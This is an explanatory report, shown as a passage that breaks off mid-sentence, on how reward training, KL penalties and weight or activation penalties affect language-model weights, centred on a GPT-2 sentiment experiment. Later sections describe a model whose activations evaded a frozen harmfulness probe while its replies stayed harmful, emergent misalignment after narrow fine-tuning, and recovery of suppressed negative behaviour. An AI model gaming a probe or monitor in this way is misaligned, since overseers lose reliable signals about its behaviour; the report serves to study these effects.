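# Reward penalties aimed at specific model weights, and whether their effects survive further training

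## Background: reward training and the parts of a language model

Reward training changes what a language model writes. The model produces texts, a scoring rule scores each one, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output) so that texts with high scores become more likely. Developers use reward training to make models more polite, to stop them writing abuse, and to improve their answers to mathematical questions.

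Reward training can transform a model's behaviour while leaving its internals nearly unchanged. In *Are PPO-ed Language Models Hackable?*, Anand and Getzen (2024) rewarded GPT-2, a small OpenAI model, for positive film-review text. Its average sentiment score on held-out prompts rose from 0.27 to 0.80, but the neurons that had promoted "useless", "mediocre" and "worthless" before training still promoted those words afterwards. As a remedy, Anand and Getzen propose adding a term to the reward that favours changing those neurons' weights. Judging this remedy requires some knowledge of how a reward changes weights and what a single neuron contributes to a text.

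### The model as a policy

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary (GPT-2 has 50,257 of them). To write, a program draws one token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text $y$ after a prompt $x$ is therefore a product:

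$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before it, and $\theta$ is the full set of weights. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning behind reward training, a policy is any rule that assigns probabilities to actions. A language model is a policy whose actions are texts, and it is usually written $\pi_\theta$.

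Pretraining develops a model's weights by teaching it to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. Fine-tuning is any further training that starts from weights that already work, and its two main forms are supervised fine-tuning and reward training. In supervised fine-tuning, someone picks good texts, and training raises the probability of every token in them. In reward training, the model generates the texts, and training can lower their probability as well as raise it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematical model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, writes both forms with one gradient formula, in which a coefficient multiplies each token's contribution. The coefficient is always 1 in supervised fine-tuning but depends on the text's score in reward training.

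### One step of reward training

Suppose the prompt is "The film was" and the aim is positive text. The model writes four continuations, and a sentiment classifier gives them rewards of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. Training uses each text's advantage, which is its reward minus the expected reward. If the expected reward is the group's average of 0.5, the advantages are 0.4, 0, 0 and −0.4. The algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make the first text more probable and the last one less probable. It then samples new continuations and repeats the process.

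The policy gradient states the nudge exactly. If $J(\theta)$ is the average reward of the texts that the model writes, then

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and over texts sampled from the model, $A_t$ is the advantage at token $t$, and $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the direction in weight space that makes the sampled token more likely. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the formula as the product of this direction and a number for how good the outcome was. So the reward sets only the sign and size of the step, and which weights move depends on which ones affect the probability of the sampled tokens. The scorer can be a classifier, a program that checks arithmetic, or a person, because the algorithm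 does not differentiate the reward.

Subtracting an expected score, or baseline, from the reward looks like a change of objective, but it is not one. For any number $b$ that does not depend on the sampled text,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[b \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = b \, \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b \, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The probabilities of all possible texts always sum to one, so no change to the weights can raise all of them at once. If every text received the same reward, the resulting updates would therefore cancel on average, but only approximately in a finite batch of samples. The baseline removes this noise, which would otherwise swamp the signal, without changing the expected gradient.

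Sampling is expensive, and so one would like to take several steps on each batch. The trouble is that after one step the samples come from a slightly outdated model, and repeated steps on them can wreck the policy. Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, deals with this by limiting how much it can gain from any one batch. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, gave the objective as

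$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)\big], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The ratio $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the version of the model that generated the batch. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearer end of that range, where $\varepsilon$ is a small setting such as 0.2. With that setting, if a token had probability 0.10 when it was generated and its advantage is positive, the objective stops rising once the probability passes 0.12. If the advantage is negative, the objective stops rising once the probability falls below 0.08. Past those points, the token adds nothing to the gradient. If the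 probability has instead moved in the wrong direction, taking the minimum preserves the gradient that corrects it. Updates for other tokens can still push a ratio past the limit, because all tokens share the same weights.

Schulman and colleagues ran tests on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The average score was −0.39 with no limit on the update and 0.82 with clipping at 0.2. PPO also needs advantages, which it usually gets from a value function, another trained network that predicts, at each token, the reward still to come.

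Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, does without that extra network. It samples a group of $G$ texts for the same prompt and compares them with one another:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of text $i$, std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and every token of text $i$ receives the same advantage $A_i$. In the film example the standard deviation is about 0.28, so the advantages are about 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Lambert points out that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions whose answers are nearly all right or nearly all wrong, because a small standard deviation makes the advantages larger.

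GRPO keeps PPO's clipped ratio, although clipping doesn't always affect the update. DeepSeek sampled 64 texts per question and made a single update per batch. The ratio is 1 by definition at a batch's first update, so clipping had no effect there.

### What the KL penalty protects

A scoring rule is only a stand-in for what its designers want. If training pursues the score without restraint, the model may find texts that score well and read badly, and Lambert lists repeated text, switches of language and strings of special characters among the results. The usual protection is a KL penalty, a cost for moving the model's output probabilities away from those of a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, most often a frozen copy from before reward training. The Kullback–Leibler divergence behind the name is

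$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The KL divergence between the new model and the reference model is zero when both give every text the same probability. It grows fast when the new model favours texts that are improbable under the reference model. A coefficient $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. With DeepSeek's value of 0.04, a sampled token with probability 0.50 under the new model and 0.25 under the reference reduces the reward by $0.04 \times \log 2$, or about 0.03.

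PPO implementations for language models usually subtract the KL penalty from the reward at each token, whereas GRPO in its original form puts the divergence into the training loss and differentiates it there. Unlike the reference model, PPO's $\pi_{\text{old}}$ changes with every batch, so clipping limits how fast the model changes, while the KL penalty limits how far it moves from the reference model in total.

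Lambert calls the penalty the most popular restraint in training from human feedback as of 2026, but many who train models to reason have stopped using it. *AgentMath* (2025), which trains a model to solve math problems with tools, omits it to encourage exploration.

### Value vectors, key vectors and activations

GPT-2 is a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. It turns each token into a vector, a list of 768 numbers, and passes that vector through twelve layers. Each layer has two parts that add their output to the vector. Attention carries information from one token position to another, and the feed-forward layer, or MLP, works on each position separately. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. The model then takes the dot product of the final vector with an embedding $e_w$ for each token $w$ in the vocabulary, which gives each token a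 score. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total.

The feed-forward layer has a simple form. If $h$ is the vector that comes in, and one leaves out small constant terms,

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = \sigma(h \cdot k_i)$$

Each $i$ is one neuron. Its key vector $k_i$ determines which inputs activate it, its activation $m_i$ is how strongly it fires, and its value vector $v_i$ is what it adds to the residual stream when active. The function $\sigma$ leaves large positive numbers roughly unchanged and maps negative ones to about zero. GPT-2 has 3,072 neurons in each layer, so it has nearly 37,000 value vectors in all.

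Keys and values are learned weights that stay fixed while the model generates text, unlike activations, which change with every token.

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model to see what they respond to. They collected the texts that activated each key most and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every sampled key. Some keys responded to a particular last word, others to a subject such as television programmes.

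On the value side, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, worked out what one neuron does to the probability of a token $w$:

$$p(w \mid h + m_i v_i) \propto \exp(e_w \cdot h)\,\exp(m_i \, e_w \cdot v_i)$$

The product $e_w \cdot v_i$ is the value vector's score for the word. This score is the same for every input, and the activation scales it. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three words, and after "The film was" the scores $e_w \cdot h$ are 1.0 for "moving", 0.5 for "long" and 0 for "dull". Suppose also that a neuron's value vector scores these words at −0.5, 0 and 1 respectively.

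| Word | Neuron silent | Activation 2 | Activation 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| moving | 51% | 10% | 46% |
| long | 31% | 16% | 31% |
| dull | 19% | 74% | 23% |

The value vector is the same in all three columns, and the percentages are rounded. "Dull" is by far the most likely next word when the neuron fires strongly, but when the activation drops to a tenth, the word's probability falls almost to what it would be without the neuron.

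Small changes to a neuron's input can sharply reduce its activation. Suppose the key vector has 768 entries, each of size 0.25, and every coordinate of the incoming vector shifts by 0.01 against the sign of the matching entry. The dot product falls by $768 \times 0.25 \times 0.01 = 1.92$, which is enough to take an activation of about 2 to nearly zero. Many tiny weight changes in earlier layers can add up to this shift.

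The learning rule adds to this. A value vector enters the output only through the product $m_i v_i$, so by the chain rule its gradient is

$$\nabla_{v_i} J = \sum_t m_{i,t} \, g_t$$

where $m_{i,t}$ is the neuron's activation at token $t$ and $g_t$ is the gradient that arrives at the layer's output there. A neuron that stays quiet on the sampled texts thus receives almost no push on its value vector. Once training has found some other way to silence it, the ordinary reward has little left to change it with. (Common optimisers rescale small gradients, which blunts the effect but does not reverse it.)

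Neurons and concepts do not match one to one. Annotators in the 2022 study could connect a concept to only 37% of the words that GPT-2's value vectors promote most, compared with 16% for random vectors. The 2020 study found that a typical input activates hundreds of neurons in a layer, and that in at least 68% of cases the layer's top word was not the top word of any of those neurons. The formula for $p(w)$ also covers only a neuron's direct effect, which later layers may amplify or cancel. Still, adjusting the vectors can change the model's behaviour. Geva and colleagues cut the toxicity of GPT-2's text by almost half by turning up just ten of them.

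### Probes

The usual tool for finding the relevant vectors among tens of thousands of value vectors is a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns to predict some property of the text from a model's internal vectors. The probe learns a single vector $w_{\text{probe}}$, and its prediction depends on the dot product of $w_{\text{probe}}$ with an internal vector. The learned vector is thus a direction in the model's internal space associated with the property.

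Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, trained such a probe for abusive language. They ran labelled internet comments from a set of about 560,000 through GPT2-medium, a larger version of GPT-2, and averaged the last layer's vectors over each comment. The probe reached 94% accuracy on validation comments. They then searched for the value vectors with the highest cosine similarity to the probe, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. These vectors promoted insults and obscenities.

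A probe's high accuracy shows that a property can be read from the representation, but the model might not use that direction when it writes. To test whether it does, Lee and colleagues subtracted the probe's vector from the last layer while the model was generating text. The average toxicity score on prompts chosen to provoke abuse fell from 0.453 to 0.245, while perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 21.7 to 23.6. The direction therefore affects what the model writes, but this experiment didn't test each value vector that resembles it.

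## Penalties on outputs, on activations and on weights

Suppose a developer wants GPT-2 to stop writing bitter film reviews, and a probe has identified ten value vectors that promote words such as "worthless". The developer can penalise the model's outputs, its activations or its weights. An output penalty lowers the reward when a classifier rates the review as negative. An activation penalty lowers it when the ten corresponding neurons fire strongly on the review. A weight penalty depends only on the vectors, for example on how far they have moved since training began, so it is the same whichever review the model writes.

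Reward training changes weights only by making sampled texts more or less probable, so a penalty in the reward matters only if it gives different sampled texts different scores. Output penalties do this, and activation penalties usually do, but a penalty that depends only on the weights gives every sampled text the same score. This restriction comes from the algorithm, since Lambert's general formula, the reward minus a weighted regularisation term, doesn't limit what the term may measure.

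### Output penalties and texts that never come up

A text outside the batch is given no advantage value, so it contributes nothing to the policy gradient. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) point out that the text's probability can still fall indirectly. Training may raise the probability of other texts, which leaves less for this one, or it may lower the probability of similar texts and generalise to this one.

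The better the training goes, the rarer the direct corrections become. Suppose a model writes something abusive once in a million texts. A training run that samples 100,000 texts has about a 10% chance of drawing even one such text, yet a billion requests from users would produce about a thousand. (Unlearning with GRPO runs into the mirror image of this problem when no acceptable answer turns up in the group.)

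Zhao and colleagues' remedy, RePULSe, trains a second language model to find the bad texts. This second model, called the proposal, learns to imitate the distribution

$$\sigma_\theta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, e^{-\kappa\, r(x,y)}$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward and $\kappa$ is a positive setting. The distribution favours texts that score badly but that the current policy might still write. With $\kappa = 0.5$, a text with reward −5 gets about 148 times the weight of an equally probable text with reward 5. The proposal matches this distribution only roughly, so RePULSe reweights its samples to correct for the mismatch. It then combines ordinary reward training with a direct push against the bad texts:

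$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[(r(x,y) - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] - \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \sigma_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $b$ is the baseline and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. The proposal keeps learning alongside the policy, because the policy's remaining faults change as it improves. The proposal's training objective favours covering many kinds of bad text over finding one kind reliably.

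The effect is clearest in a toy experiment by Zhao and colleagues, who trained DistilGPT2, a compressed GPT-2, on the single prompt "This man is a". The model wrote only two tokens, few enough that they could calculate the total probability of output containing a word from a list of mostly swear words. PPO and a simpler policy-gradient method cut that probability quickly at first and then hardly at all. RePULSe kept cutting it and reached a far lower probability, with nearly the same average reward.

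They then trained two small chat models, with 135 million and 1 billion parameters, on 20,000 prompts, some of them adversarial. Every method got the same number of samples, but RePULSe uses half of its samples for the proposal, so it made half as many policy updates. It still gave a better trade-off between average reward and the frequency of bad texts, though for the smaller model only in the range where bad texts were already rare. It also seemed to resist an attack that appends an optimised token string to the prompt, but that test covered only ten prompts.

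The gains may partly reflect quirks of the reward model, because the same model supplied the training signal and scored the texts, which counted as bad if they fell below a cut-off. The advantage also depended on training close to convergence. With weaker KL penalties, which slow convergence, ordinary methods that used the same number of samples for twice as many updates stayed well ahead.

RePULSe's more thorough search for bad texts makes little difference in principle to the ten value vectors, because it determines which texts lose probability but not which weights change. If the easiest way to make bitter reviews rare is to keep the ten neurons inactive, training may leave the vectors as they were.

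### Why a weight-only term drops out of the reward

It is natural, then, to put the vectors into the reward. Let $g(\theta)$ be any number that depends on the weights alone, such as the sum that Anand and Getzen add to theirs, the distances of ten chosen vectors from their original values. With a coefficient $\lambda$, the new reward is $r(x,y) + \lambda g(\theta)$, and the policy gradient becomes

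$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r + \lambda g(\theta))\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[r\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] + \lambda g(\theta)\,\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]}_{=\,0}$$

The factor $g(\theta)$ is the same for every text, so it can be moved outside the average. The remaining average is the one shown to be zero in the discussion of baselines. A reward term that depends only on the weights is therefore a baseline, and adding it does not change the expected update.

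In GRPO, the weight-only term cancels exactly in every group. If two texts have rewards of 0.9 and 0.3 and the term adds 0.05 to both, the rewards become 0.95 and 0.35. The mean rises from 0.60 to 0.65, the standard deviation stays at 0.30, and the advantages remain 1 and −1. Adding 5 instead of 0.05 would also leave the advantages unchanged. If the vectors drift and the term later doubles, both texts in the later group receive the same increase, so the term does not reinforce the drift.

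This can seem wrong, because the average reward really does rise when $g(\theta)$ rises. The true gradient of the new average reward is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r] + \lambda\, \nabla_\theta\, g(\theta)$$

and its last term is exactly the push on the vectors that the designer wanted. The policy gradient omits that term because it treats rewards as plain numbers that arrive from outside.

GRPO subtracts the bonus from the advantages immediately, but PPO does so only once its value function has learned to predict the bonus. Until then, every advantage is too high by roughly the same amount. At the first update on each batch, this excess has no effect on the gradient on average, but it adds noise because the batch is finite. On later updates with the same batch, clipping stops the excess from cancelling completely, and the small remainder only discourages large changes in token probabilities.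 Neither the noise nor the remainder contains information about which way the chosen vectors should move.

### The same term in the loss

The missing push is easy to restore. Training software differentiates the loss with respect to every weight, so a designer can take $\lambda g(\theta)$ out of the reward and subtract it from the loss instead. With learning rate $\eta$, a chosen vector $v$ then changes at each step by

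$$\Delta v = \eta\,\big(\nabla_v J + \lambda\, \nabla_v\, g\big)$$

where $J$ is the average ordinary reward. The second part acts at every step, whatever texts the model has sampled. The term is now a loss regulariser, and what it does to the vector depends entirely on which quantity the designer chooses.

In a simplified example, a neuron's value vector has only two coordinates and starts at $v_0 = (3, 4)$. The first coordinate is the vector's component along $u$, a unit vector in the probe's direction for negative sentiment. The second represents everything else the neuron contributes.

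| Term in the loss | Push on the vector | End point from (3, 4), if nothing opposes it |
|---|---|---|
| $-\lVert v - v_0 \rVert$ | Further from the original, in the direction it has already moved | None |
| $\lVert v \rVert^2$ | Straight towards zero | (0, 0) |
| $(u \cdot v)^2$ | Towards zero along the probe direction only | (0, 4) |

Rewarding distance from the original value is the crudest of these. The distance has no defined gradient at the start, so the small updates from the ordinary reward determine which way the vector first moves, and the regulariser then pushes it further in that direction. The regulariser rewards the points (3, 10) and (9, 4) equally because both are six units from the start at (3, 4), even though the vector is exactly as negative as before at (3, 10) and three times as negative at (9, 4). Distance also has no maximum, so without a cap the vector can keep moving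 until the model's text becomes incoherent.

Shrinking the vector to zero has a definite end point, and each step removes a fixed fraction of the vector. But it also destroys the second coordinate, which may be useful in sentences unrelated to film reviews. A smaller vector also doesn't guarantee a smaller effect, because training could halve the vector and roughly double the activation through a larger key vector, leaving their product about the same.

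Shrinkage along the probe direction looks the most sensible in theory, since it doesn't change the second coordinate. Its success depends on the probe, because the penalty doesn't affect any other directions along which the model expresses negativity. The penalty uses the square of $u \cdot v$ because penalizing $u \cdot v$ itself would push it below zero and make the neuron promote praise.

When the neuron is quiet, the reward does little to counteract any of the three terms, and the regulariser can move the neuron's value vector a long way without changing the reward. Optimisers that rescale small gradients may even turn a tiny $\lambda$ into full-sized steps. But the reward also won't reflect damage on other texts, where the neuron does fire. This comparison comes from analysing the formulas, and only experiments could establish how much of a behaviour each regulariser would remove from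 a working language model.

### The KL penalty, where the answer is reversed

The choice between reward and loss also arises for the KL penalty, and researchers have tested it there. Let $f_\theta(y)$ be any quantity that may depend on both the sampled text and the weights. The gradient of its average has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[f_\theta(y)] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[f_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big]}_{\text{sampling part}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta f_\theta(y)\big]}_{\text{direct part}}$$

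The sampling part changes which texts the model writes, while the direct part changes the value of $f$ on a fixed text. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) calls these the score-function and path-wise derivatives, respectively. A term in the reward supplies only the sampling part, and a term in the loss supplies only the direct part.

For a weight-only term, the sampling part of the gradient is zero, so the whole gradient comes from the direct part. The reverse is true of the plain estimate of the KL divergence, the log ratio $\log \pi_\theta(y) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. The reference model is frozen, so differentiating the log ratio on a fixed text gives $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$, which averages to zero over texts sampled from the policy. The log ratio therefore works as a penalty in the reward, but if it is placed in the loss,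 its gradient is zero on average.

GRPO avoids this by using a different estimate in its loss. With $q = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi_\theta(y)$, the estimate is

$$q - 1 - \log q$$

Since $q$ averages 1 over texts from the current model, adding $q - 1$ leaves the estimate's average unchanged and usually makes it less noisy. But Tang and Munos show that for a single choice, such as one token, differentiating this estimate yields the gradient of $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, which has the two models in the opposite order from the intended penalty. All of the restraint comes from the $q - 1$ term, which was added to reduce noise, so halving that term halves the restraint and dropping it leaves none.

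| Term | Expected gradient from the reward | Expected gradient from the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Weight-only term $g(\theta)$ | Zero | The intended gradient |
| Log ratio | The intended gradient | Zero |
| GRPO's estimate | Biased | That of a reversed divergence, token by token |

The table assumes that the texts come from the current model, as they do at the first update on each batch. Under that condition, a version of the penalty also works in the loss. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proves that half the squared log ratio has the right gradient, even though it is a biased estimate of the divergence.

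Tang and Munos checked the zero-gradient case in a small problem where they could calculate every probability. They started a policy far from its reference and tried to reduce the divergence between them by differentiating the log ratio. The divergence grew instead, probably because the updates were pure noise and the parameters drifted.

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) made the comparison on full-sized language models, training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems. They computed the KL penalty with either the log ratio or GRPO's estimate, placed it in either the reward or the loss, and tested several penalty strengths. With the log ratio in the loss, some runs became unstable, and the stable ones did about as well as runs with no KL penalty, as expected when the penalty's expected gradient is zero. Training was stable with GRPO's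 estimate in the loss, but putting that estimate in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every strength.

Putting the log ratio in the reward worked best. With a penalty coefficient of 0.05, it improved Qwen's scores over GRPO's usual arrangement by a relative average of 6.21% in mathematics and 19.06% in college physics, chemistry and biology. Llama gained more in mathematics (15.94%) than in the sciences (3.65%). Both models did better with the log ratio in the reward than with the usual arrangement, but two models with opposite patterns are weak evidence about which subjects benefit more.

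Shah and colleagues suggest that the log ratio in the loss made the runs unstable by adding variance, even though its average gradient was zero. A large weight-only bonus could do the same if the algorithm's baseline doesn't absorb it. In that case, changed weights or broken text would not show that the bonus was working as intended.

A second common restraint has to go in the loss for the same reason as a weight-only term. Lambert describes how OpenAI, when training InstructGPT, added the log-probability of pretraining documents to the objective to stop reward training from eroding general language skills. The model doesn't sample those documents, so their log-probability is the same whichever reply it writes. If it were added as a bonus on each reply, it would cancel, just as the distance of ten vectors does.

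### Penalties on activations

An activation depends on both the text and the weights, so both parts of the gradient can be nonzero, and they have different effects. Suppose the model writes a bitter review or a kind one with equal probability, and a neuron fires at 2.0 on the bitter one and 0.4 on the kind one, for an average of 1.2. A penalty in the reward can lower the average to 0.56 by reducing the bitter review's probability to 10%, while the neuron still fires at 2.0 on that review. A penalty in the loss can reach the same average by weakening the neuron's response to the bitter review to 0.72, while both reviews stay equally likely.

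The reward version therefore selects texts based on what happens inside the model as it processes them. Any change in how the model processes a given text is a side effect.

The most detailed example is *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire. The team used probes to train Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model, to make fewer false claims. One pair of probes locates factual claims in an answer and estimates whether each is false. When they flag a claim, a separate prompt instructs the model to maintain, retract or correct it. Two more probes score the retractions and corrections, and the reward multiplies their score by ratings for legibility and relevance. The team trained the probes on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model with access to web search, and then used them in its place. Over the first 300 training steps, the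 probe rewards cost about $3,800 in computing, compared with an estimated $344,000 for using Gemini each time.

False claims fell by 58%, but most of that reduction depends on monitoring and corrections that run alongside the model. Of the 58 points, 35 came from inserting corrections into the answer while the model was still writing it, which made the rest of the answer more careful, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. Only 10 came from the trained model making fewer false claims unaided. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections, the untrained model achieved a reduction comparable to the trained model's 31% when its corrections were kept out of the running text. The 10 points do not seem to come from saying less, since the number of factual claims per answer barely changed, from 63.6 to 63.4. The evaluation used the same grading tools that had labelled the probes' training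 data, although Prasad and colleagues also audited the labels by hand.

The reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model rather than those of the model being trained. The score therefore depends only on the prompt and the output text, which makes this an output penalty in this report's classification, even though a probe does the scoring. The frozen copy was chosen to prevent the model from raising its score by rearranging its own activations. To game the score, the model would have to find text that misleads the frozen copy, which is harder.

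Internal features can also determine how much credit each token gets. *SAEPO* (2026) builds token-level training signals from a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts an activation vector into a longer list of numbers, most of them zero. These signals can separate the tokens responsible for a score from other tokens in the same text.

Changing the activation on a fixed text requires differentiating through the model. *PragWorld* (2025), a study of how well language models keep track of a conversation, does this in its simplest form. Its loss includes the mean squared output of the feed-forward layers identified in earlier tests as harmful to the task, so every training step makes those layers contribute less on the same examples.

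When a penalty targets a probe's score, training can change the signal the probe measures instead of the behaviour. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tests how serious this problem is. One starting model was a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct that no longer refused harmful requests. At each training step, the model wrote replies, a probe scored its activations on every token for harmfulness, and the loss pushed each score below a set margin. A KL term kept the model's behaviour on ordinary requests close to the original.

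With a frozen probe, the activations soon crossed to the harmless side of the probe's boundary while the replies stayed harmful. Refitting the probe after every update made harmful replies much less common, and the selected models kept at least 95% of their original performance on general benchmarks. The method also made Qwen3-14B more honest under pressure to lie.

The trained model rarely gave the refusals one would hope for from a safe model. It often reinterpreted the request instead, for example answering a request for bomb instructions with a recipe for chicken fajitas, a "bomb dish". A newly trained probe could still detect harmfulness from the trained model's activations about as well as from the original's. The paper describes this as a benefit, because monitoring still works. It also means that training directly on activations changed the model's behaviour greatly but left the information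 about harmfulness in place.

The rest of the loss can outweigh a penalty whose coefficient is too small. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) instead uses a constraint that has no coefficient. The paper studies the broad misbehaviour that can appear after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data, and traces it to a small set of directions in the residual stream. During fine-tuning, the intervention removed the activations' component along those directions at three layers, at every token, so the model had to learn without them. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% after ordinary fine-tuning to none in 2,100 responses from three training runs. The constraint kept a new behaviour from forming, which is easier than removing one that pretraining has already built into the value vectors.

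## The GPT-2 experiment that rewarded changes to chosen weights

Anand and Getzen tried a weight-only reward term by rewarding GPT-2 for moving ten of its value vectors away from their original values. They report that the weights changed, even though such a term shouldn't alter the expected update. They did the work as their final project for a course on sequential decision making at Brown University and posted it as a preprint in 2024. The preprint describes the ordinary reward training in some detail but covers the runs with the added term in a single paragraph.

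### The model, the reward and the chosen vectors

The starting model was a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on 50,000 strongly positive or negative film reviews from the website IMDb. The model continued a prompt, and DistilBERT, a small classifier also fine-tuned on IMDb reviews, scored how positive the result was. Anand lists the PPO settings in *hacking-gpt*, a later web page about the project: at most 40 new tokens per text, 128 texts per batch, four passes over each batch, a clipping range of 0.2 and an initial KL coefficient of 0.001. That coefficient is so small that a text must become about 22,000 times more probable than it was under the reference model before its reward falls by 0.01.

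To choose the vectors, Anand and Getzen trained a linear probe to separate negative reviews from positive ones, much as Lee and colleagues had done for abusive comments. They then ranked GPT-2's value vectors by cosine similarity to the probe. Most of the vectors they classed as negative were in the second half of the network, and the six they print come from layers 6 to 9 (GPT-2's twelve layers are numbered 0 to 11 in the code).

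Some of these vectors probably do more than make film reviews negative. One promotes "bad", "horrendous" and "problematic", but another promotes "negligible", "diminished" and "fewer", which also appear in neutral statements about quantities. The two researchers mention that subtracting negative vectors from the residual stream can suppress negative text, but they give no figures, so it is unclear how much the ten vectors they later targeted contribute to such text.

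### What ordinary PPO left in place

DistilBERT supplied both the reward and the test score, so part of the rise from 0.27 to 0.80 under PPO without the added term may reflect wording that this particular classifier scores highly.

Almost all the weights that changed kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with their original values. Cosine similarity is hard to judge by eye when it is this close to 1. For two vectors of equal length with similarity $c$, the relative shift is

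$$\frac{\lVert w - w_{\text{original}} \rVert}{\lVert w_{\text{original}} \rVert} = \sqrt{2(1-c)}$$

With $c = 0.9998$ this gives $\sqrt{0.0004}$, or 2%. Anand and Getzen also ran versions in which only two or four layers could change. Most similarities in those versions were slightly lower but still well over 0.9995, the value that corresponds to a shift of about 3%.

A 2% shift has little effect on the words a value vector promotes. If the vector has a cosine similarity of 0.30 with the embedding of "worthless", turning it by that amount directly away from the word lowers the similarity only to about 0.28. So it is unsurprising that the top words for all six printed vectors were the same after training.

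Both checks depend only on a vector's direction, so they can't detect a change in its length. Halving a value vector would leave its cosine similarity with the original at 1 and its list of top words unchanged, but it would halve the neuron's contribution at any given activation. PPO's small steps make it unlikely that a vector shrank that much, but comparing lengths would have shown whether any did. The similarity code Anand prints in *hacking-gpt* also covers only layers 10 and 11. If that code produced the reported figure, the best evidence about the printed vectors is their unchanged word lists.

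The reviews became positive even though the ten neurons did not all fire less. Anand and Getzen measured the neurons on held-out prompts that tend to draw negative replies, and the results were mixed, with some firing more strongly after training. Anand and Getzen also used the logit lens, which applies the model's output embedding to the residual stream at earlier layers to show which words the model favours partway through its computation. Negative words received less support overall, and the reduction was spread throughout the network.

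The two researchers suggest that randomness in the choice of vectors may explain the mixed activations. Alternatively, training may have left these neurons unchanged and offset their contribution elsewhere. In either case, PPO can't have worked only by silencing the ten neurons.

An earlier tutorial published by EleutherAI, a research group, describes training an IMDb-tuned GPT-2 in the opposite direction, towards negative reviews. It used trlx, the reinforcement-learning library that Anand and Getzen also used. By default, trlx lets only the last two layers change, so every value vector in layers 0 to 9 was frozen. After the prompt "This movie was really", the original model gave "bad" a slightly lower probability than "good", while the trained model made "bad" about 7.5 times as likely. This is one prompt and the reverse task, so it isn't a replication, but it shows that reward training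 can shift sentiment sharply without changing the layers that hold the six printed vectors.

The default also matters for the two-layer version of the experiment. If that version trained the last two layers, the six printed vectors survived because training could not change them. The main run is more informative because the preprint describes it as training the full model.

Anand and Getzen partly recovered the negative behaviour in the PPO-trained model, bringing its average score back down from 0.80 to 0.43.

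### A bonus for distance

The added term was meant to make the model lose its negative vectors instead of working around them. In slightly simplified notation, the new reward was

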